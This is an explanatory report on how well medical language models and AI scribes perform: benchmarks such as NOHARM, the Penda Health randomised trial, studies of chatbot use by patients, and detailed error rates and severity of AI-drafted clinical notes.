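In the specialists' column, 17 of the 20 answers were harmless, or 85%. The 95% interval for the share that would be harmless over many such questions runs from 62% to 97%. If the true share were 62%, a sample of 20 would have about a 2.5% chance of containing 17 or more harmless answers, and if it were 97%, the chance of 17 or fewer would also be about 2.5%. The share of harmful answers could therefore be as low as 3% or as high as 38%. This interval was calculated with the Clopper–Pearson method, which the researchers also used for the exam scores.

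The interval for the generalist physicians' 19 out of 20 runs from 75% to almost 100% and overlaps heavily with the model's. Specialists considered three of the model's answers and one of the generalists' harmful. If both were equally safe, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 60% of the time. The pilot therefore gives no evidence that the model was more dangerous, but it could easily have missed a large difference.

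Having 11 generalists rate each answer makes its rating more reliable, but it doesn't increase the number of questions. If the true rates of harmful answers were those the specialists observed, 15% for the model and 5% for generalist physicians, a study would need about 140 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is seven times as many as Google collected.

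## Do good test results carry over to real care?

Good test results carry over only partly to real care. The best models now outscore physicians on difficult simulated cases, and physicians who consult a model tend to write better treatment plans. When clinics in Kenya tried an AI assistant with thousands of patients, the clinicians' notes and plans improved, but the patients did not measurably recover better. Members of the public who asked chatbots for medical advice did no better than people who didn't use them. None of these studies used Med-PaLM 2 or MedLM.

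### Harder tests

Exam questions like those in MedQA no longer distinguish the leading models, so researchers have built tests that look more like practice. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, consists of 5,000 health conversations with patients or clinicians. The model being tested writes the next reply, and a second model grades it against a rubric that physicians wrote for that conversation, with criteria such as whether the reply tells the person to go to an emergency department.

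Few of the conversations are real. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a language model generated most of them from situations that physicians had listed. OpenAI reports that its models' average scores doubled between GPT-4o and o3. However, the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that scores fell by a third in the worst case, and that models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information. Newer models have probably improved on these 2025 results.

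NOHARM is closer to hospital work. It is based on electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist answers from the record (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, *First, do NOHARM*). The researchers rewrote 100 of these cases to hide the patients' identities and made ten variants of each, with changes that should not affect the advice. Three physicians then rated every plausible action, such as ordering a particular blood test, on a scale from 1 (doing it could cause severe harm) to 9 (not doing it could cause severe harm).

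In the 2026 version of the study, the researchers compared 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. Depending on the system, following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

The main NOHARM score combines precision, the share of a model's recommendations that experts consider appropriate, with recall, the share of the appropriate actions that the model recommends. The two make an F1 score:

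F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Both shares are weighted by severity, with mild, moderate and severe errors counting 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a case calls for three actions, one at each level. A plan that omits only the mild one has a recall of 32/33, or 97%, while a plan that omits only the severe one has a recall of 9/33, or 27%. Both plans contain two of the three actions, but if neither includes anything inappropriate, their F1 scores are 98% and 43%.

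The automatic grader is strict and often counts an omission when a plan implies an action without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. Wu and colleagues therefore warn against reading the percentages as rates of harm to real patients.

NOHARM also gives the model a short, tidy description of the patient, whereas a real record may run to hundreds of pages. *MLCR-AA*, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, uses questions about long, fragmented medical records like those insurance reviewers read. An answer passes if it is complete and does not contradict the record. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, passes 43.9% of the time. The highest score for accuracy alone is 98.9%, and the highest for completeness is 64.8%. So current models seldom contradict the record but often leave out something important,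 which is also the main problem in NOHARM.

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, imitates a panel of physicians with different approaches. It starts with little information, then asks questions and orders tests until it settles on a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes the original evaluation, which used 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and measured accuracy and the cost of the tests ordered. MAI-DxO diagnosed 85.5% of the cases correctly, compared with 20% for 21 experienced physicians. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the physicians had worked without textbooks and other help they would normally have.

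A study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 partly answers that objection, because its physicians could use reference materials. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that they diagnosed 36% of the very hard cases, against 83% for MAI-DxO. On more typical emergency cases, the physicians scored 47% and MAI-DxO scored 80%. Lack of access to reference materials therefore doesn't explain the gap.

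The simulation still removes much of what makes diagnosis hard. A simulated patient doesn't forget to mention a medicine or leave before the test results come back. The physicians were also generalists, while a hospital would usually send the hardest cases to a specialist. Even after a correct diagnosis, a patient still has to be treated.

Researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, went further by including actual emergency cases. An OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors in their experiments, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). In one case, the model identified from the record that a patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, could explain the inflammation around the heart. This is good evidence that a model can reason from real notes. But the hospital had already treated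 these patients, so staff had decided what to ask, examine and write down before the model received the records.

### Does medical tuning still help?

Google's figures for MedGemma are the best argument that good test results carry over to real care. According to the model card for the first version, the 27-billion-parameter text model scores 87.7% on MedQA, compared with 74.9% for the general Gemma 3 model of the same size. For the 4-billion-parameter versions, the scores are 64.4% and 50.7%. The 27-billion-parameter model can match Med-PaLM 2's best score and is small enough for a hospital to run on its own machines.

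Such gains can disappear in a fair comparison. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared several medical models with the general models they came from, choosing the best prompt for each model separately. With three solved examples in the prompt, the medical models did better in only 12% of comparisons, significantly worse in 38%, and tied in the rest. The study predates MedGemma, but it suggests that some earlier gains came from prompts that suited the medical model. MedGemma's gains may also be narrower than its exam scores suggest, since its accuracy fell more than that of the general models when Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options.

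To check whether a developer could cheat on NOHARM, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a small MedGemma model on the public cases until it had nearly memorised them. The model scored almost perfectly on those cases but gained no comparable advantage on the private ones. Because they were trying to make it memorise the cases, this doesn't show that careful tuning fails, but it does mean that a hospital that tunes a model on its own cases should test it on different ones.

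A leading general model is probably the better choice for answering difficult questions if a hospital can send its data to an outside service. MedGemma makes more sense when records have to stay on site, the internet connection is poor, or the task is narrow enough to tune and test for. A hospital using MedGemma also controls when the model changes, which MedLM customers could not do.

A medical product can be specialised without a specially trained model, though. The four clinical tools in NOHARM search guidelines and journal articles, and as a group they beat the four best general models. The medical publisher AMBOSS makes one of the tools and reports that it had the highest F1 score, 86.15%. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference between the four tools in how often they made severe errors, so ranking first is a weak reason for a hospital to choose one over the others.

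Part of the clinical tools' advantage may come from their built-in instructions. Adding a prompt that asked for complete advice improved the general models but made the clinical tools worse, probably because the tools' makers had already written their own instructions. The clinical tools still performed better than the general models with the added prompt.

A test from late 2025 produced the opposite result. On 1,000 questions from MedQA and HealthBench, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all did better than OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two widely used clinical tools. The tools' answers were less complete and took less account of context. Both results may be right, because searching the literature should help more with a specialist's question than with an exam question or a worried patient's. The products have also changed since.

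Clinicians have adopted these tools quickly, so it matters which of these results is closer to everyday use. Wu and colleagues report that 66% of American physicians use language models. They also cite an estimate from OpenEvidence, made in the company's own funding announcement, that more than 100 million Americans were treated in 2025 by a physician who had used such a tool. When Wu and colleagues typed a subset of the cases into clinical products by hand, the scores were lower than through the programming interface wherever they could compare the two. The tests were run on different dates, which may account for some of the difference, but a benchmark score may slightly overstate the performance of the product a doctor uses.

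### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and works without a doctor in the room. Penda built an assistant called AI Consult into its record software. As the officer fills in the record, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o without the patient's identifying details. The model checks the notes and returns advice, with a red alert if something appears wrong or dangerous. The officer doesn't have to ask for the advice and can ignore it.

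In the first study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, which covered 39,849 visits, Korom and colleagues (2025) reported that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They estimated that it would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda alone. These figures are encouraging, but OpenAI was a partner in the study, and an error in a record does not necessarily mean a patient was harmed. Penda also had to encourage its staff to use the tool, so a clinic that only switches it on may see less benefit.

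A randomised trial followed in 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 52 clinical officers at 16 clinics to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients and followed them for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, as judged by experts.

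| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Admission to hospital or death | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the record | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the record | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Comprehensive clinical note | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |
| Correct antibiotic use for fever | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |

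An odds ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common with AI Consult. The interval for treatment failure includes 1, so the trial did not show a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer and 1 more treatment failures per 1,000 patients.

Before adjustment, the failure rate was higher in the AI group (2.2% of patients) than in the control group (2.0%), which seems to contradict the adjusted result. This is probably because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, saw 23% of the AI group's patients but 9% of the control group's. If failures were more common at clinics like that one, the AI group would have a higher failure rate even if the software had no effect. The adjustment corrects for this imbalance.

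Better plans did not lead to better recoveries, partly because most of the patients were going to get well anyway. About 98% of patients in each group had no treatment failure, which left little room for improvement. Fourteen days is also too short to see the benefit of changes such as better treatment for high blood pressure. Penda already audited its clinicians' work, so its standard of care may have been unusually high. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in rare outcomes such as death.

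The improvement in the notes may also overstate the improvement in care. The reviewers judged diagnoses and plans from the record, and AI Consult comments on the record, so some officers may have written down more of what they were already doing.

The officers also often didn't fully follow the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers followed it fully in only 195 cases and partly in another 573. The experts thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 716 cases. Even if those included all 82 cases of neutral or unsafe advice, the other 634 concerned good advice, so officers in this trial failed to act on sound advice much more often than the model gave dangerous advice.

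When an officer does act, the benefit to one patient can be large. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that she heard a whoosh in an infant's chest, a possible sign of a heart defect. She said she would have missed it on any other day, and credited AI Consult. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment. Rare cases like this might not visibly change a 14-day average.

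The assistant cost about four cents per patient in model fees. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, although the share of feverish patients who received them hardly changed. The fees don't include the cost of building and maintaining the software. Still, there was no sign of harm and a small benefit is plausible, so a clinic could reasonably decide to use the assistant. The trial was too small to rule out rare harms, and the model it tested is now well out of date.

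### Doctors and patients with a chatbot

AI Consult gives advice without being asked. Most tools wait for a question, so the result also depends on the person who asks it.

Early trials with doctors were disappointing. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for those with GPT-4 and 74% for those with only their usual resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored much higher than the physicians who used it.

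Wu and colleagues ran a newer trial with 101 generalist physicians and a much stronger model, GPT-5.4. Each physician wrote plans for six NOHARM cases: two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resources they chose, including commercial clinical tools. This crossover design compares each physician with themselves, so differences in skill between physicians matter less. Physicians wrote better plans in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources.

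The physicians with AI still scored lower than the leading models alone. Some never opened the chat, and those who did sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case. In the transcripts, the model made many good recommendations that the physicians then left out of their plans. If the physicians had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested to their own ideas, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and the model's suggestions in those chats. This means the physicians knew things that the model had missed.

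That result was calculated, not achieved by the physicians, and it depends on a rubric that rewards completeness. In a clinic, a plan with 20 items may be harder to carry out than one with six. A physician may also leave out a suggestion for a good reason that the rubric doesn't capture.

Patients are in a harder position, because they often can't tell which symptoms matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios and asked them to name a possible condition and decide where to seek help, if anywhere. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots or to a control group that could use any source, such as a search engine.

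When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. Some users left important details out of their messages. Others received a correct suggestion among several wrong ones and didn't pick it.

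The study tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024. Current models are better at asking follow-up questions, so a repeat of the study might well have a different result. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and someone who is really in pain may describe it more fully or may panic. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji concludes from this and related research that, for now, patients should not use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care). That advice is reasonable for someone with chest pain, but less obviously right for someone who would otherwise use a search engine, since the control group did no better.

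### How a correct answer can be wrong for the patient

One NOHARM case shows how a good test score may not lead to a good decision. In it, a doctor asks whether a patient who reacted to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer immunotherapy, can have the next dose.

After a mild reaction to an infusion, the patient can usually have the drug again. The team gives medicines to prevent another reaction, runs the infusion more slowly and watches the patient closely. An exam could fairly accept that as the correct answer.

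The patient is a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma. During her reaction to the drug, her skin turned blue from lack of oxygen, her blood pressure and heart rate became unstable, and she had violent chills. This was a grade 3 reaction, and the guidance is to stop the drug after grade 3 or 4. She has recovered, her next dose is due in two weeks, and she wants to continue.

If the doctor's question mentions only "an infusion reaction", the model may give the answer for a mild one, which would be a good answer to the question as written. A careful model would reply with a question about how severe the reaction was, and a system connected to the health record could look it up if someone had recorded it. NOHARM avoids this problem because the researchers added missing details to the cases.

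A model can also give the wrong advice even when it has the details. Wu and colleagues included the severity in the case, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer mentioned it but still recommended going ahead with preventive medicines and a slower infusion, on the grounds that there were no alternatives and the patient wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose, involving her oncologist, referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, and considering another attempt only where intensive care was available. The grader found no errors in GPT-5.5's plan.

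Small changes in wording can also affect performance. All the models did worse on the NOHARM variants, even though specialists had confirmed that the changes should not affect the advice. The clinical search tools were affected less. A real referral may include details that don't affect the advice, such as an old knee injury or holiday plans.

Even GPT-5.5's answer helps only if the doctor acts on it. A doctor who has promised the patient her next dose may prefer the other plan, which sounds careful and lets her have it. The doctor could also cancel the dose as advised but overlook the referral, and the patient would lose a treatment that a specialist might have found a safe way to continue.

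Finally, the guidance may change after the model is trained, for instance if oncologists found a safe way to restart nivolumab after severe reactions. A system that searches current guidelines still has to find the right version for the country. Penda's developers instructed AI Consult to follow Kenya's national guidelines, because a model trained mostly on medicine from rich countries may recommend a test that the clinic can't do.

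## How does a recorded visit become a clinical note, and how often is the note wrong?

An ambient scribe converts the recorded visit to text, and a language model drafts the note from that text. In most studies that count errors by draft, between a third and 70% of drafts contain at least one error, and omissions are usually the most common kind. Physicians at UC Davis Health judged that about one draft in 20 contained an error that could seriously harm the patient if left uncorrected. All of these figures come from other products, as there seems to be no published error rate for notes drafted with MedLM.

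### One visit, from consent to filing

Augmedix Go, a scribe for emergency departments, was one product that used MedLM. According to the journalist Fox, in *HCA deploys AI from Augmedix for acute care documentation in EDs*, Augmedix developed it with physicians at four HCA hospitals and combined its own fine-tuned models with models from other companies, including MedLM. The announcement doesn't give MedLM's exact role, but MedLM worked on text, so it must have been used after the speech recognition.

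Suppose a man with chest pain comes to one of these emergency departments with his wife. The doctor first asks for permission to record. Augmedix said that 99% of patients in the HCA pilot agreed. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of another scribe, Abridge, at clinics in Hawaii, where patients agreed aloud and the clinician documented their consent in the note. If the doctor starts recording only after the man agrees, the draft will omit anything he mentioned earlier, such as a fall that morning.

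The doctor carries a phone in a coat pocket, connected to a Bluetooth microphone. Emergency doctors often see a patient several times, with other patients in between, and Augmedix Go could capture these separate conversations. If the doctor forgets to record the last one, the draft may lack the final decision. The microphone picks up only sound, so if the doctor notices that the patient's calf is swollen but doesn't say so aloud, the scribe can't include it in the draft. In an article on The Hospitalist's website, Maxim Topaz, who studies AI at Columbia University's nursing school, told Federal Practitioner that drafts systematically under-represent such findings.

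Speech-recognition software then turns the audio into a transcript. A passing trolley may drown out the man's answer about allergies, or the software may mishear the name of a medicine. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested five digital scribes by playing them recordings of 14 simulated clinic visits in a quiet room. The four scribes that produced full transcripts made an average of 13.9 errors per visit that could have affected the note, but only 19.5% of those errors reached it.

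The language model probably corrects many of the others from context, but it can also replace an unclear word with a plausible wrong one. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited 565 notes from three commercial scribes. One note listed cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet, instead of Cetraben, a skin cream. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed it might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

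The software also has to work out who is speaking, a step called diarisation. If the man's wife mentions her own tablets, the draft note may list them as his. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that an AI scribe at UC Davis recorded a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's.

Next, the language model receives the transcript with a template and instructions. SOAP is a common template, with sections for what the patient reports (subjective), what the clinician finds (objective), the assessment and the plan. The model may write examination findings because the template has a place for them, even if nobody examined the patient. Two of the three scribes that Fox and colleagues audited described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations.

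The model can also record a plan as already done. If the doctor says she wants an ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, the draft may state that the man has had one. In one consultation in the audit, the clinician suggested a thumb splint and immediately switched to a wrist brace, but two scribes recorded the splint as treatment given. One scribe, unlike the others, repeatedly left out the diagnosis that the doctor had told the patient, so the next clinician would see the advice without the reason for it.

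Drafting introduces errors even when no audio is involved. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reports on GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency visits, written from the hospital's records. Of these summaries, 42% contained hallucinations, 47% contained omissions, and only 33% were free of errors.

The wording of the prompt can greatly affect how many errors a note contains. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write notes from the same 25 consultations with different prompts. One revision reduced major omissions from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from four to one. The revised prompt told the model to include all important negative findings, such as the absence of a fever, and to mark a problem's status as unknown if nobody had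 mentioned it.

Another change, having the model extract a list of facts before writing the note, made the notes much worse, with 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions. Two scribes built on the same model could therefore have very different error rates. A published rate for Augmedix Go would have depended on Augmedix's instructions as well as MedLM.

The doctor then reviews the draft. If it lists the wife's tablets, she can delete them if she notices the mistake, but if it leaves out the man's allergy, she has to remember it herself, perhaps after seeing several other patients.

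Finally, she approves the note and the software files it in the electronic health record. In the Hawaii pilot, the company deleted recordings and transcripts after 30 days, after which nobody could check a note against the conversation. Clinicians also reuse text from earlier notes. Fox and colleagues cite an estimate that duplication between successive notes in hospital records is 54% to 78%. Clinicians who never met the man could therefore copy a wrong allergy into later notes.

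### How often are drafts wrong?

The UC Davis study is one of the closest to everyday use. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians who volunteered for the pilot used a scribe for 7,545 notes. They rated 356 of the drafts, typically about four hours after the visit.

| Type of error | Drafts affected | Drafts with a potentially serious error of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 (2.0%) |
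| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| Real information wrongly included or misattributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 (1.4%) |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 (0.6%) |

Some drafts had more than one kind of error. In total, 19 drafts (5.3%) contained a potentially serious error, and 68% raised no concerns. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of all 7,545 drafts contained a potentially serious error before review.

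The true numbers may be higher. The physicians had no transcript to compare with the draft, so they could easily have overlooked a missing detail they had forgotten themselves. They were also early adopters, who may be more forgiving than other doctors. And most rated fewer than the 20 drafts Taylor and colleagues had requested, so the sample may not be representative.

The scribe's supplier also tracked how much physicians changed 960 of the drafts. Physicians left 14.9% unedited, and the median draft had 9% of its words changed. Such light editing doesn't necessarily mean they reviewed the drafts carelessly, since far more than 14.9% of the rated drafts raised no concerns. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another changed 69.3%, a difference that probably reflects personal style as well as errors.

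Clinicians in other pilots gave similar accounts. In Hawaii, they rated 494 notes for accuracy on a five-point scale and gave 86.6% one of the top two scores. They filed 21.1% without edits. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, a randomised trial of the scribes DAX and Nabla, clinicians reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally".

Researchers find more errors when they know in advance what the note should contain. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) describes a test at MedStar Health, a hospital group in the Washington area. The researchers turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A researcher playing the patient and a medical resident playing the doctor read them aloud to two commercial AI scribes, and the residents then checked the 44 drafts for errors. They found 127 errors, or 2.9 per draft, and 31 drafts (70%)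 had at least one.

The two products made nearly the same number of errors, but the mix differed. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. A quarter of the second product's errors were irrelevant or misplaced text, such as a long passage about steroid injections unrelated to the visit. Such a note might annoy a doctor without being dangerous, so the 70% includes some fairly harmless drafts.

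Anderson and colleagues checked the notes from each of 14 visits against a list of the key information that a good note should include. On average, the five scribes omitted or misreported 26.3% of it, and about three-quarters of the errors were omissions. The best scribe averaged 16.7%. The one free product did much worse than the four commercial ones, at 46.1%.

All five scribes' notes correctly included 35.8% of the key facts, while 4.3% were missing or wrong in every note. Most errors therefore depended on which scribe was used, and a second scribe would often have recorded what the first one missed. Medicines caused the most problems, as in a visit by a pregnant woman whose baby was moving less than usual, where two scribes omitted her aspirin allergy.

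The audit by Fox and colleagues is the most recent of these studies, and most of its notes date from August 2026. A strict review confirmed at least one error in 31.3% of the notes. The researchers gave the scribes no patient record, and without one the scribes often invented a name or sex. One note called a patient "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand. Some of these errors might be less common in a hospital. Leaving out invented identities and dates reduces the share of notes with an error to 24.8%.

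Errors also get past the draft stage. Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found that AI scribes had put wrong drug names and diagnoses into National Health Service records (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*).

### How serious are the errors?

At UC Davis, physicians rated each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm), assuming that nobody corrected it. Their ratings included:

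- 0 for advice about substance abuse that the clinician never gave
- 2 for the spouse's anxiety medicine in the patient's note
- 4 for an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan
- 5 for leaving out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed.

The ratings depend on each physician's judgement. One gave a 3 to a note that wrongly described the patient as taking methadone, an opioid. Another physician might have considered that more dangerous than the aspirin. Unlike an outside reviewer, though, the rater knew the patient.

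Other researchers have judged the seriousness of errors differently. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) tested seven scribes on eight acted consultations in the UK. Four doctors rated each error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal). Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. In all three studies, hallucinations were more likely to be serious than omissions.

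| Study | What counts as serious | Hallucinations that were serious | Omissions that were serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 4 or 5 on a scale from 0 to 5 | 22% | 11% |
| Draper and colleagues | Average of 4 or more on a scale from 1 to 5 | 18.8% | 5.3% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Could change diagnosis or treatment | 44% | 16.7% |

Omissions were so much more common, however, that they often made up most of the serious errors. They accounted for 60% of the serious errors in the UK test and 77% of the major errors in GPT-4's notes. But at UC Davis, nine drafts had serious hallucinations and seven had serious omissions. A doctor who checks only whether the statements in a draft are true could therefore miss a large share of the dangerous errors.

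Adding up severity scores can give a misleading impression of a scribe. If five trivial errors with a score of 1 count as much as one fatal error with a score of 5, a dangerous product can look no worse than an untidy one. Draper and colleagues therefore also calculated an exponential score for each error:

Impact = e^w − e

Here w is the doctors' average rating and e is about 2.718. An error rated 1 scores 0, one rated 2 (negligible) scores 4.67, and one rated 5 (fatal) scores 146, so a fatal error counts as much as about 31 negligible ones. The exact curve is a choice, but it makes sense to give the worst errors some extra weight.

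Anderson and colleagues found only one error that they thought could kill a patient. In a simulated case of pneumonia with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the doctor planned to admit the patient immediately and start a specific dose of an intravenous antibiotic. The free scribe wrote that the doctor would consider admission and start antibiotics only if tests confirmed an infection. The written plan sounds reasonable, so a nurse who hadn't heard the conversation would have little reason to question it.

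### Noise, masks, accents and interpreters

Most of these tests used clear recordings, but the Veterans Health Administration, which provides healthcare to US military veterans, used recordings that were harder to hear. Its researchers recorded five acted primary care visits and had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from the audio. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 30 raters then scored the notes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They used a modified version of the PDQI-9 questionnaire, which rated ten aspects of each note from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 50.

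NEJM Clinician reports that two of the visits included some accented speech, one had speakers wearing masks, and one had background noise. The human notes scored higher in all five visits. The largest gap was in a visit about back pain, where the human notes averaged 43.8 and the scribes' notes 20.3. A news report reposted on the blog Awesome Capital (2026) identifies this as the noisy visit. The Hospitalist reports the gap was also wider than usual with masks. The published accounts give no separate result for accents.

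Noise is a plausible explanation for the very low score, but the study can't show how much of the gap it caused. Only one visit had background noise, and that visit also differed from the others in its subject and speakers. A better test would compare the same visit with and without the noise.

*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues, 2025) reports a Toronto test of six scribes on four standard consultations, with additional audio used to introduce office sounds, interruptions and other voices. Unrelated conversation and extra speakers affected the accuracy of both transcripts and notes. Some scribes still wrote excellent notes from slightly faulty transcripts, while others did the reverse. The researchers rated the notes from all six scribes good to excellent overall, but none of the scribes was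 consistently free of errors.

Emergency departments are noisy, with plenty of unrelated conversation. A director at an HCA hospital said that Augmedix "got the note content right" despite the noise. That is encouraging, but it is one doctor's opinion in the company's announcement, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of the notes' accuracy in these conditions.

Interpreters add another source of error. For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) scripted five visits between an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient, with 20 deliberate interpreter mistakes in total. Of the two scribes tested, one carried 11 of the mistakes (55%) into its notes and the other carried 12 (60%).

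In one visit, the patient said in Spanish that he didn't hear well and had ringing in one ear, but the interpreter mentioned only the ringing. One scribe then wrote that he had "no other hearing problems". In another visit, the interpreter left out a child's wheezing, but one scribe recorded it anyway, presumably from the original Spanish.

A clinician who speaks no Spanish would probably have repeated nearly all of the interpreter's mistakes about what the patient said. One scribe repeated 80% of those mistakes and the other repeated all of them. A scribe that understands both languages might therefore improve on the usual note, but a test with 20 errors is too small to show how often.

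### Why do the rates run from 1% to 70%?

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Rates for all errors vary even more. Much of the variation comes from what the researchers counted.

| Study | Visits | Who judged | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Acted | Two doctors per note, with a senior clinician settling disagreements | Sentences in the note with a hallucination | 1.47% |
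| Asgari and colleagues | Acted | The same doctors | Sentences in the transcript that the note wrongly omitted | 3.45% |
| Anderson and colleagues | Acted | Researchers with a list of key facts | Key facts missing or wrong | 26.3% |
| Fox and colleagues | Acted | AI models with strict instructions | Notes with at least one error | 31.3% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Real | The patient's own physician | Drafts that raised at least one concern | 32% |
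| Biro | Scripts based on real visits | Residents who had read the script aloud | Drafts with at least one error | 70% |

The lowest rate is per sentence, and a note has many sentences. Asgari and colleagues examined 12,999 sentences in 450 notes, or about 29 per note. If each sentence had a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, independently of the others, the share of notes with at least one would be:

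1 − (1 − 0.0147)^29 ≈ 0.35

A rate of 1.47% per sentence could mean that about 35% of notes contain a hallucination. The real share is probably somewhat lower, because hallucinations tend to cluster in the worst notes. The study also included several prompts that performed badly, so the average doesn't describe the best version.

The omission rate looks small for a similar reason. Its denominator is all 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, including greetings and small talk that no doctor would write down. The 1,712 omissions come to 3.8 per note. That is more than the two per draft in the MedStar test, even though this study had the lowest percentages and MedStar had the highest, with errors in 70% of drafts.

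Real and simulated visits also differ in ways that could raise or lower the measured error rate. Real patients interrupt, mumble and change the subject, which makes an accurate note harder to produce. But errors in real visits are also easier to miss, because a busy doctor checks the note from memory, whereas a researcher can compare it with a script and find every missing detail. UC Davis may have a lower rate than MedStar partly because its physicians noticed fewer of the errors.

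Even with the same notes, the result depends heavily on the standard for what counts as an error. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, an AI model first proposed possible errors. Two models from different companies then reviewed the important ones, with instructions to reject any they reasonably could, and a third model settled disagreements. To test how much those instructions mattered, the researchers had one of the reviewing models judge the same proposed errors again for 115 of the notes, this time with instructions to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if it was minor.

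The share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. The choice of model also mattered, as the other company's reviewing model found errors in 54.8% of the same notes with the strict instructions.

Clinicians seem to be closer to the lenient standard. A physician on the research team agreed with 20 of 21 errors that the strict review had accepted, and an independent clinician agreed with 12 of 12. But they also judged every rejected error they saw to be genuine, nine for the physician and four for the independent clinician. The models had rated those 13 errors important, so they aren't typical of all the errors the review rejected. Still, the headline figure of 31.3% is probably lower than a typical doctor would give.

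A hospital therefore can't compare one supplier's claimed error rate of 1% with another's 30% unless it knows what each supplier counted, because the two products could be equally good.

### Are notes written by people any better?

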